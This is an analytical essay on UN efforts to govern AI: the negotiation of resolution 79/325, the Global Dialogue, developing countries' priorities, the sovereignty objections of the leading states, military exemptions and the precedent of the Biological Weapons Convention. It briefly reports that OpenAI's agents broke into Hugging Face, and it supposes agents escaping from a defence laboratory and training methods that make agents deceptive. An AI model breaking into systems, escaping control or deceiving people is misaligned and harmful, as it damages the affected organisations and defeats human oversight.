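| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Without a vote | Closing digital divides is part of the Global Dialogue's purpose | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics |

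The United States and China accepted developing countries' priorities willingly. The United States drafted the first General Assembly resolution on AI and put "for sustainable development" in its title. Four months earlier, at the Bletchley Park summit, both countries had signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. Neither used that word in its own General Assembly resolution, and each supported the other's text.

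American diplomats wanted the resolution to pass without a vote, so they probably chose subjects that most members already cared about. If so, developing countries influenced the text before anyone negotiated it. But the United States may also have preferred to discuss frontier AI in smaller groups, where it had more influence.

The Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on the internet, data and AI, is part of the Pact for the Future. The Pact opens with a warning about "catastrophic and existential risks" in general, but the Compact's passages on AI do not repeat that warning. On the day the Pact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Developing countries can evidently protect a text they value from an objector.

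In the Compact, states agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly set out the details a year later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, which limits both bodies to non-military AI. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) and to close digital divides. Its discussion of safety also comes under this purpose.

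### What negotiators removed from the drafts

The drafts of resolution 79/325 allow a more direct test. If development priorities displaced severe risk, the passages on danger should have shrunk from one draft to the next as those on capacity grew.

Costa Rica and Spain began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed that the Panel do horizon scanning and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Three weeks later, both tasks were gone from the zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced clause by clause.

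| Draft | The Panel's main tasks | Capacity in the Global Dialogue | Planned follow-up text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; give early warnings; start research on capacity gaps | Share capacity-building programmes | None |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts; identify capacity gaps and model biases | Share programmes | None |
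| First revision, 15 May | Assess research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Share information on programmes and identify gaps | A General Assembly declaration |
| Second revision, 4 June | Same | "Capacity gaps", without detail | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | Same | Access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills | A General Assembly resolution |
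| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | Same | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same | Same | "Common understandings" |

Negotiators dropped the early warnings in March, three months before the long clause on computing and skills appeared. They also removed the Panel's task of researching capacity gaps, so the cuts affected its work on development as well as risks.

Safety, like capacity, became more prominent in the plans for the Dialogue during the negotiation. The February and March papers did not list safety among the Dialogue's functions. In May it appeared towards the end of the list, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. By June, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment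 and Functioning* (2025), it came first.

Losing the early warnings also mattered less because the Panel could still publish briefs on subjects of its choice. It did so in September 2026 to warn about loss of control.

In the third revision, the follow-up text proposed a resolution on AI governance, which was a point of contention in the talks, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The fourth revision, which the United Nations circulated, proposed "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The two ambassadors leading the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed that draft under a silence procedure, so it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one delegation presumably objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text more than five weeks later.

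The adopted text replaced the proposed negotiations with "consultations" and the declaration with "common understandings". The original proposal was the closest the Assembly came to a negotiating mandate on civilian AI, although the declaration would have covered AI in general and would not have been binding. CADE does not identify the objectors. Developing countries are not the obvious candidates, because a new resolution would have given them another chance to ask for computing power and money.

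### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. There were four themes:

- opportunities and implications of AI
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
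- human rights, transparency and human oversight

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a programme with two hours each for opportunities and divides, and three hours each for safety and human rights. Safety therefore had 30 percent of the thematic discussion time, more than divides had. But the safety session covered far more than severe risk, so 30 percent is an upper limit on severe risk's share. The session also ran at the same time as the one on human rights, so a delegation with one AI expert had to choose between them. Governments gave their general statements in a separate plenary about "harnessing the benefits of AI for all", a title that encouraged them to talk about topics other than safety.

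Guterres did mention severe risk. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he put safety first among his four priorities and capacity third. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks, but he devoted more of the passage on safety to children than to frontier AI.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". The first was that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity. The second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The third was that governments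 and companies must respect human rights and protect children, and the fourth was that nobody can govern AI alone.

These four points of convergence take up about 170 words, none of which concern severe risk. The closest is a phrase about weighing opportunities against "risks", which could mean risks of any kind. The point on divides takes up more than a quarter of the text. The summary also covers the main discussions, including the one on safety, so severe risk may take up a larger share of the whole document.

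Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs draft the chairs' summary, and no delegation has to approve it. López and Tammsaar could therefore have reported that several governments feared losing control of AI, even if others disagreed. The lack of required approval also makes the summary weak, because a government can later say it never agreed to it. Since no delegation had a veto, a veto can't be the direct reason that severe risk is missing from the convergence points. The co-chairs may have heard no convergence on the subject, or they may have avoided a topic that would annoy powerful members.

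According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The convergence points contain no red lines.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The new co-chairs must take the first co-chairs' summary into account when they consult governments on the "common understandings". Because governments will have to agree on those, it will probably be harder to add a subject that the first co-chairs left out of their main points.

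### The developing countries' case

The G77 began in 1964 with 77 members, now has 134, and usually issues statements jointly with China. In their Havana declaration of September 2023, its leaders treated science and technology mainly as a means of development and rejected technological monopolies that hold poorer countries back. Its members differ greatly in wealth and in their views on AI, but many share three concerns.

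One concern is unequal access to the internet and computing power. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, reports that 2.2 billion people lack internet access (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). According to Scientific Panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. South Centre (2026), a research organisation set up by developing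 countries, asked the Dialogue for financing and measurable progress on commitments states had already made.

The potential gains from AI are large. A country with few radiologists could use it to read scans, and a farmer could get better weather forecasts. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, as saying in Geneva that "People don't want better AI, they want better jobs". From this point of view, delaying the spread of useful AI also leads to deaths, even if they are not treated as a security emergency.

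Developing countries also point to current harms. AI systems often work badly in African and Asian languages, and fraud and faked images do more damage where courts and regulators have few resources. A minister dealing with these problems at home may find it odd to spend an international meeting on systems that only a few foreign companies can build.

Finally, some governments suspect that safety rules would protect the countries already in the lead. Suppose states agreed to require anyone training a very large model to first pass tests costing $50 million. The rule would apply equally to OpenAI and to a group of universities in East Africa, but only OpenAI could afford to comply. Existing companies would face less competition, even if the rule wasn't intended to protect them.

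Recent history gives these suspicions some basis, and a country that depends on another for its AI has good reason to ask who will decide what is too dangerous to share. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on advanced AI chips, citing national security. It exempted 18 allies and partners and set limits for most other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In July 2026, participants at a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues said many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The US government had just held up the release of one such model.

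Catastrophic risk is a problem for poor countries as well as rich ones. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of the population where hospitals are scarce. The G77's argument is about priorities and who writes the rules, and a government can accept it while still wanting frontier AI to be safe.

### Support for safety in developing countries

Before the Dialogue, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the ITU's summary, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is some of the best evidence that governments prefer to talk about development. But the summary does not separate rich governments from poor ones, and people who ranked safety first may have been thinking of child safety or fraud rather than catastrophe.

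Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. People in rich countries are therefore probably not the only ones who put safety first. Aneja and Gupta, who work at Digital Futures Lab in India, criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always good and for putting opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights in the Dialogue. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier AI companies.

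Some governments have done more than make speeches. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) reports that many countries in the Global South care most about who has access to frontier models and on what terms, but also that the United Arab Emirates has published a framework for frontier risks and Brazil has passed a law on AI. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. Costa Rica's technology minister co-chaired the safety session in Geneva, and Mozambique raised loss of control in the Security Council in 2023.

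Safety and capacity also overlap. Urvashi Aneja told the Dialogue that a lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides. A health ministry that buys an AI system, for example, needs someone who can test it. The same skills would help a country judge whether a frontier model had become dangerous, but developing countries have few people with them.

### Crowding out and bargaining

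Development priorities could keep catastrophic AI risk off an agenda in two ways. One is crowding out, in which subjects compete for limited time and staff, and the less popular ones are left off without anyone opposing them. The other is bargaining, in which governments withhold agreement on one subject until they get something they want on another.

The remedy depends on why severe risk is missing from the agenda. If other topics have crowded it out, a separate meeting would help and an offer of money would make little difference. If developing countries are bargaining, a separate meeting would make no progress until someone offered money.

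There is some evidence of crowding out. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and the governments' statements in Geneva ran into the second day. Capacity-building is also already well established inside the UN. Officials told the Dialogue that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. In Kingdon's terms, capacity-building already has solutions and staff who want governments to adopt them.

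Even so, competition for agenda space can't fully explain why catastrophic AI risk is rarely on the agenda. Safety got a longer session than capacity-building. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the Panel's report had extended the UN's work on AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The Security Council spent a meeting in September on the dangers of frontier AI, with nothing else competing for time, and still appears to have adopted no text.

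There is less public evidence of bargaining. None of the drafts of resolution 79/325 made cooperation on safety depend on help with computing power, and no developing country appears to have offered to accept safety rules in return for such help. Guterres asked for safety baselines and a Global Fund for AI in the same speech but did not link them. Diplomats often make such offers privately, so deals may exist without appearing in the drafts. On the available evidence, development priorities are a reasonable explanation for the small share of the Dialogue's time given to severe risk, but a weak one for the lack of a mandate, because no developing country is known to have blocked one.

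### Issue linkage and the ozone fund

Negotiators can sometimes win agreement on two proposals by combining them when each would fail alone, which political scientists call issue linkage. Suppose leading AI states would gain 10 units from safety rules and developing countries would lose 2, while a fund for AI capacity would leave the leading states 3 units worse off and developing countries 5 better off. Together, the proposals would leave the leading states 7 units better off and developing countries 3 better off.

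| Proposal | Leading AI states | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | +10 | −2 |
| Fund alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +7 | +3 |

Developing countries would reject the rules alone and leading states would reject the fund alone, but both groups would accept the two as a package. Linking proposals can therefore help a consensus body reach agreement, because those who lose from any single proposal could otherwise block it.

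States made a deal of this kind to protect the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators and the substitutes cost more. Their future production could have cancelled out much of the other countries' cuts.

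At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. For example, if a refrigerator factory using CFCs cost $10 million and one using a substitute cost $12 million, the fund could pay the $2 million difference. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting. Members set the first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

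The fund's governance also addressed the fear that donors would control it. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join besides money, because it restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out.

### What an AI bargain would exchange

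A comparable bargain on AI would exchange access to the technology for cooperation on safety. Leading states could offer money, computing time, training for local evaluators and seats on the bodies that write safety tests. In return, developing countries could adopt common tests, report serious incidents and refuse to host companies trying to escape stricter rules elsewhere. That refusal could become valuable if large data centres spread to more countries.

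The ozone deal would be hard to copy because its money paid directly for what the treaty required, and engineers could calculate the extra cost of converting each factory. Paying for computing power in general would not make frontier AI safer and could help more groups build dangerous systems. Funding evaluators, secure data centres and incident reporting would be closer to the Montreal model and would also address Aneja's complaint about oversight. But a government that wants cheap computing power might reasonably consider this funding a poor substitute.

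Developing countries also have less to trade than China and India had in 1990. Most are not about to build frontier AI, so the leading states do not need their restraint in the same way. Developing countries' strongest assets are their markets and their votes in the General Assembly. China complicates the comparison because it speaks alongside the G77 at the UN while its companies are among the leaders in AI.

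A fund to pay for computers in developing countries would help if the main obstacle were those countries' reluctance to accept safety rules. In 1990 the United States already wanted rules on ozone, though it was reluctant to pay other countries to follow them. In September 2026, by contrast, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and a fund would not address that objection.

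## Sovereignty and the states that lead in AI

Sovereignty is the principle that a state has final authority over what happens on its own territory. Governments use the word for at least three different complaints about AI, and addressing one may not address the others. Donald Trump, for example, objects to international AI governance because of who would make the rules, so money for developing countries would not answer his objection.

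### Three objections

Some governments don't want outsiders to regulate their companies. Suppose an international body required a licence to train any model above a certain size. American officials would then have to enforce a limit on American companies that Congress had never passed. The United States presses this objection hardest, and Russia makes its own version of it.

Governments may also refuse to let outsiders inspect secret systems. An agreement on frontier AI is hard to trust unless someone can check compliance, and checking might require visits to data centres or tests of models that intelligence agencies use. States rarely raise this objection in public, because no government appears to have formally proposed inspections. The main sign of it is that nearly all states accept military exemptions from AI rules.

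The other complaint is that rules may bind latecomers more than leaders. A ban on training very large models would do little harm to a country whose companies had already trained several. China, Pakistan and many African states raise this objection. In the Security Council in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or monopoly. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", according to the United Nations summary. A year later Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was the gap in power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, Xinhua reported.

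| Objection | Who presses it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rules on domestic industry | The United States above all, and Russia | Common standards that each state writes into its own law |
| Inspection of military or secret systems | Few states openly, but most accept military exemptions | Ways to check compliance without revealing secrets |
| Unequal rules for leaders and latecomers | China, India, Pakistan and many African states | Limits on the leaders too, and shared access to the technology |

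Concern for sovereignty can also lead a state to want international rules. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework, arguing that without one a few countries and companies would have immense power over everyone else. Liberia's ambassador argued in 2026 that any technology affecting sovereignty and war-fighting was the UN Security Council's business, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio warned the Council against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies or their models.

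### The United States

American policy hardened quickly. The United States drafted the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. In August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, it let the resolution creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue pass without a vote. American diplomats were willing to vote alone that day, and cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

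Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He put his trust in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the United Nations transcript. He argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation, concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He offered other countries complete packages of American AI technology that allies could use to build "sovereign AI ecosystems".

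Those ecosystems would not be sovereign in the sense most African speakers had in mind, since a country that runs on American chips and models depends on continued American permission. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led technology partnership, that countries should not try to control every layer of the supply chain. He called his alternative "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This is a sensible aim for a small country that could never build everything itself, but partners who adopt it must accept more dependence on foreigners than the United States does.

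Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. 尚 and 谭 reported that he said rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States was therefore willing to join discussions but opposed turning them into a negotiating mandate.

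Trump's remarks on AI changed more than his policy did. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) covered Guterres's warning two days later. Trump then wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

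By late November, Trump accepted that AI had dangers someone should manage, but not that anyone outside the United States should have a say in how to manage them.

There are reasonable arguments for this position. The United States would bear much of the burden of limits on frontier AI but has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. Many other members are not democracies, and some might use safety rules as an excuse to control what AI systems tell their citizens. But not all American companies share the administration's view. According to Reuters, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that international decisions would require cooperation.

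### The vote on the Panel's members

The clearest test of support for the American position came on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Secretary-General had recommended them as a single list. The Assembly often approves appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The result is in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026):

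| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Included China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against | 2 | Paraguay and the United States |
| Abstained | 2 | Tunisia and Ukraine |
| Did not vote | 72 | The remaining members |

The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. AP (2026) also reported that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the experts. Guterres said the experts were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN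 bodies.

Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert, not American sovereignty. Its delegate supported the Panel but accused the expert of close links to Russian state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's own delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Israel, which often votes with the United States at the UN, joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel.

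The appointment gave the Panel no authority over any company or government. American officials may still have feared what its work would lead to, since negotiators in 2025 had considered a follow-up declaration. But the only authority the United States could have lost through this vote was some influence over how other governments understand AI.

Under a consensus rule, either the United States or Paraguay could have blocked the appointments. Because the Assembly decides by vote, the Panel started work and published its preliminary report less than five months later. The majority did not need American help because experts can write a report without US approval.

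### China

Chinese officials say the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong called for a global framework with broad consensus and a stronger voice for developing countries. According to Xinhua, he also wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on risks, including those that arise within AI itself. The News International reported that China wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

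In the same speech, Fu defended each state's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. On 24 November he told the Council that China opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was probably thinking of American limits on chip exports and Pax Silica.

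China therefore mainly objects to unequal rules, even though it is second only to the United States in frontier AI. Its language about internal affairs could also suit a government that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres or reject criticism of AI surveillance at home.

China supports the UN as the main channel, but it has also built an institution outside it. In July 2025 it proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and by September 2026 the World AI Cooperation Organization existed in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. Hosting it gives China a venue where it has more influence than it has at the UN.

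It is hard to know how much oversight China would accept. As long as the United States refuses any international rules, Chinese diplomats can support them in general without saying whether inspectors could enter Chinese laboratories. They also ask for frameworks based on "broad consensus", which would probably let China reject terms it disliked. But China already requires companies to pass security assessments before offering many AI services to the public, so it has less reason than the Trump administration to object to regulation as such. Its support for the UN may be sincere as long as foreigners would not check compliance.

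### Russia and India

Russia's delegate told the Security Council in September 2025 that a race to build AI without matching efforts on safety could pose an "existential risk to humanity's future". But he argued that the Council was the wrong place to deal with it. He said Western states held too many of its fifteen seats and might use them to preserve their technological lead. He made a similar complaint about the Bletchley Park summit and later meetings on responsible military AI, asking who would decide which uses were responsible.

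He wanted states to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in a new UN body on information security, and military AI in the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission. He pointed out that all three are open to many more states than the Council. They also work by consensus, so Russia can block a decision in any of them. In September 2026 a Russian diplomat went further, saying that states should set controls on AI nationally and that international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Two months later Russia won the vote on its own AI draft in a General Assembly committee, so its support for consensus seems to depend on whether it has the votes.

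India has called for international cooperation but is wary of rules that others write. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for collective efforts on governance and standards. That November, his government issued guidelines that advised against a separate AI law for the time being. In December 2023, India voted with Russia, Belarus and Mali against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, because it wanted to keep the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. For more than half a century, India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five states as nuclear powers. It would probably raise the same objection to a treaty that let existing frontier AI developers continue but kept newcomers out.

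### Why the UN's new bodies don't cover military AI

States have kept military systems out of the UN's civilian AI process from the beginning. The American-drafted resolution of March 2024 covered only non-military AI systems, as did the Chinese resolution four months later. When states created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, they limited both to the non-military domain. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

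The exclusion made agreement easier because no delegation had to ask its defence ministry what it would disclose, and states could point to the CCW and the Assembly's disarmament committee as places to discuss weapons.

Frontier AI doesn't divide neatly along this line, though. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Panel can study how a company's public model behaves, but its mandate does not extend to what armed forces do with a version of the same model. Several subjects that matter for catastrophic AI risk are therefore out of its view:

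- the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons
- loss of control of an AI system on a classified network
- cyberattacks by AI agents that an army has built or directed
- pressure on generals to deploy a system before its testers have finished, because a rival may do so first

Other forums cover military AI only in part. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with weapons that select and attack targets, so its talks largely exclude AI systems that advise commanders or write software for cyberattacks. The UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI is broader, but no body has the task of drafting rules under it. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead escaped from a defence laboratory, no UN body would have had a clear duty to investigate, and the public might never have learned of it.

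Keeping the exemption in a future treaty would also create a loophole. If states agreed to limit the size of civilian training runs, a government could avoid the limit by moving a project into a military facility.

Defenders of excluding military systems can reply that the Panel might not exist without the exclusion. Much of what the Panel learns about civilian systems will also apply to military ones, because a training method that makes a civilian agent deceptive will do the same to a military agent. Still, the United States voted against appointing the Panel, even though it can't examine military systems or inspect anything. This suggests that the main US objection is to outside authority over AI companies, and that protecting secrets would become an issue later, if anyone proposed inspections.

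### Does the consensus rule block action or reveal a refusal?

One view is that consensus itself prevents action. In the CCW, 98 states wanted or were open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and Russia and the United States could still remove the word "negotiate". Under a vote, the willing states could have begun drafting. Supporters of this view don't think every leading state must take part from the start. A finished treaty can attract governments that would never have helped to write it. American policy on AI also changed completely within two years, so it could change again.

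States without frontier laboratories also have some power over frontier developers, because these companies want to sell their products abroad. The European Union's AI Act already applies to American developers that put their models on the European market. A large group of countries could set common safety conditions for access to their markets, even if the US government objected.

The opposing view is that the rule only makes a refusal visible. An agreement on frontier AI would have to change what happens in a few countries, and no voting procedure can make their governments cooperate. The Panel's estimates of who has the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers give a rough idea of the problem:

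| States that join an agreement | Share of this computing power covered |
|---|---|
| All except the United States and China | About 10% |
| All except the United States | About 25% |
| All except China | About 85% |
| All | 100% |

Even these shares may overstate the reach of an agreement that left out a leading state, because developers could move work to places where the rules did not apply. They may also understate its reach, since governments could regulate sales as well as computing.

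Supporters of this view can add that powerful states choose their forums. Russia directs discussion of military AI to bodies where it can block decisions. If members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began to vote, the states that build the weapons might leave. In that case, the consensus rule would be more a result of their power than a cause of the deadlock.

American conduct since September 2025 fits this second view well. The United States has rejected global governance of AI in both the Security Council, where it has a veto, and the General Assembly, where it doesn't. But it has also agreed with China on a narrow arrangement about AI incidents, so the administration can evidently accept some commitments when it chooses the partner and the terms.

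But the two views are partly about different decisions. Willing states can start drafting without the states that lead in AI, although a consensus rule can stop them from doing so. Limiting training in American or Chinese data centres requires the cooperation of the country concerned, even under majority voting.

In 2024, no government appears to have proposed a negotiating mandate on catastrophic AI risk. Low priority and competing concerns explain this better than either view does. American refusal was a smaller obstacle then than it is now, since the Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Park declaration, and the General Assembly could have approved a mandate by vote.

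### What evidence would settle the argument

The best test would be to change the voting rule while keeping the states and the proposal the same. For example, supporters of a CCW protocol could take their November text to the General Assembly. If they won a mandate and wrote a treaty that changed how Russia or the United States behaved, consensus would have been a serious obstacle. If they won the vote but both countries carried on as before, their refusal would have mattered more.

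Researchers could also watch what happens when a leading government changes its position while the consensus rule stays the same. If a future American president supported regulating frontier AI and a consensus body agreed on a mandate within a year, that would suggest that opposition from powerful states had been the main obstacle. If a small state instead blocked the mandate over an unrelated dispute, that would suggest the consensus rule was a larger part of the problem.

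Dario Amodei has proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as verification. If a government put these forward as separate proposals, the responses would help show why states resist rules on catastrophic AI risk. If the United States opposed even the ban, which would not burden law-abiding companies, it would be objecting to international rules of any kind. If the leading states accepted the ban but rejected verification, they would be protecting their secrets. If developing countries resisted because the required tests were too expensive for their own companies, the problem would be unequal rules, which funding and different terms might solve.

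## Biological weapons: a ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention was agreed in 1972 and has been in force since 1975. Its regular meetings keep biological weapons permanently on the international agenda, but its members have never agreed on a way to check whether anyone is breaking the ban. States would be repeating this arrangement if they agreed to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons but rejected verification.

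### What the convention bans and what it lacks

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so there is no list of forbidden germs. A vaccine company may keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria, but it could hardly justify a tonne of dried spores. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that this wording also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. It would therefore cover a weapon designed with AI.

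The convention had 189 members by May 2025, but it has no inspectors and no agency of its own. A few officials support it on roughly $2 million a year, judging by figures in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff.

A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about alleged violations at laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, and the proposal failed.

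The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections in the original negotiations. Western governments went ahead without them, partly because they thought germs made poor weapons. Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union then joined the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the leak only in 1992.

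Even so, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) attributes much of this to the convention. The weapons are also slow and unpredictable and can infect the attacker's side, which probably helped limit their spread.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures and concluded that some, especially in combination, could be useful. In 1994 a special conference gave a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The group started work in January 1995.

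By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned years of disputed drafts into a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would declare their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors from a new organisation would visit a random selection of these sites, and could investigate if one member accused another of cheating.

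On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not save it. The United States had three main objections:

- Inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because peaceful laboratories use the same equipment as weapons laboratories.
- Inspectors might learn secrets about American biological defences or American companies' products.
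- Other states might use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials.

The first objection has some merit. If a country hid one weapons laboratory among 1,000 similar sites and inspectors visited 50 at random each year, they would have a 5 percent chance of reaching it in any year and about a 40 percent chance over ten years. Even if they reached it, they might see only equipment that could also make vaccines. Supporters replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier and more expensive. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

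The worry about company secrets was also reasonable, because even a tiny sample of a valuable microbe can reveal the product. But the chemical industry had already accepted inspections under rules that protected confidential information.

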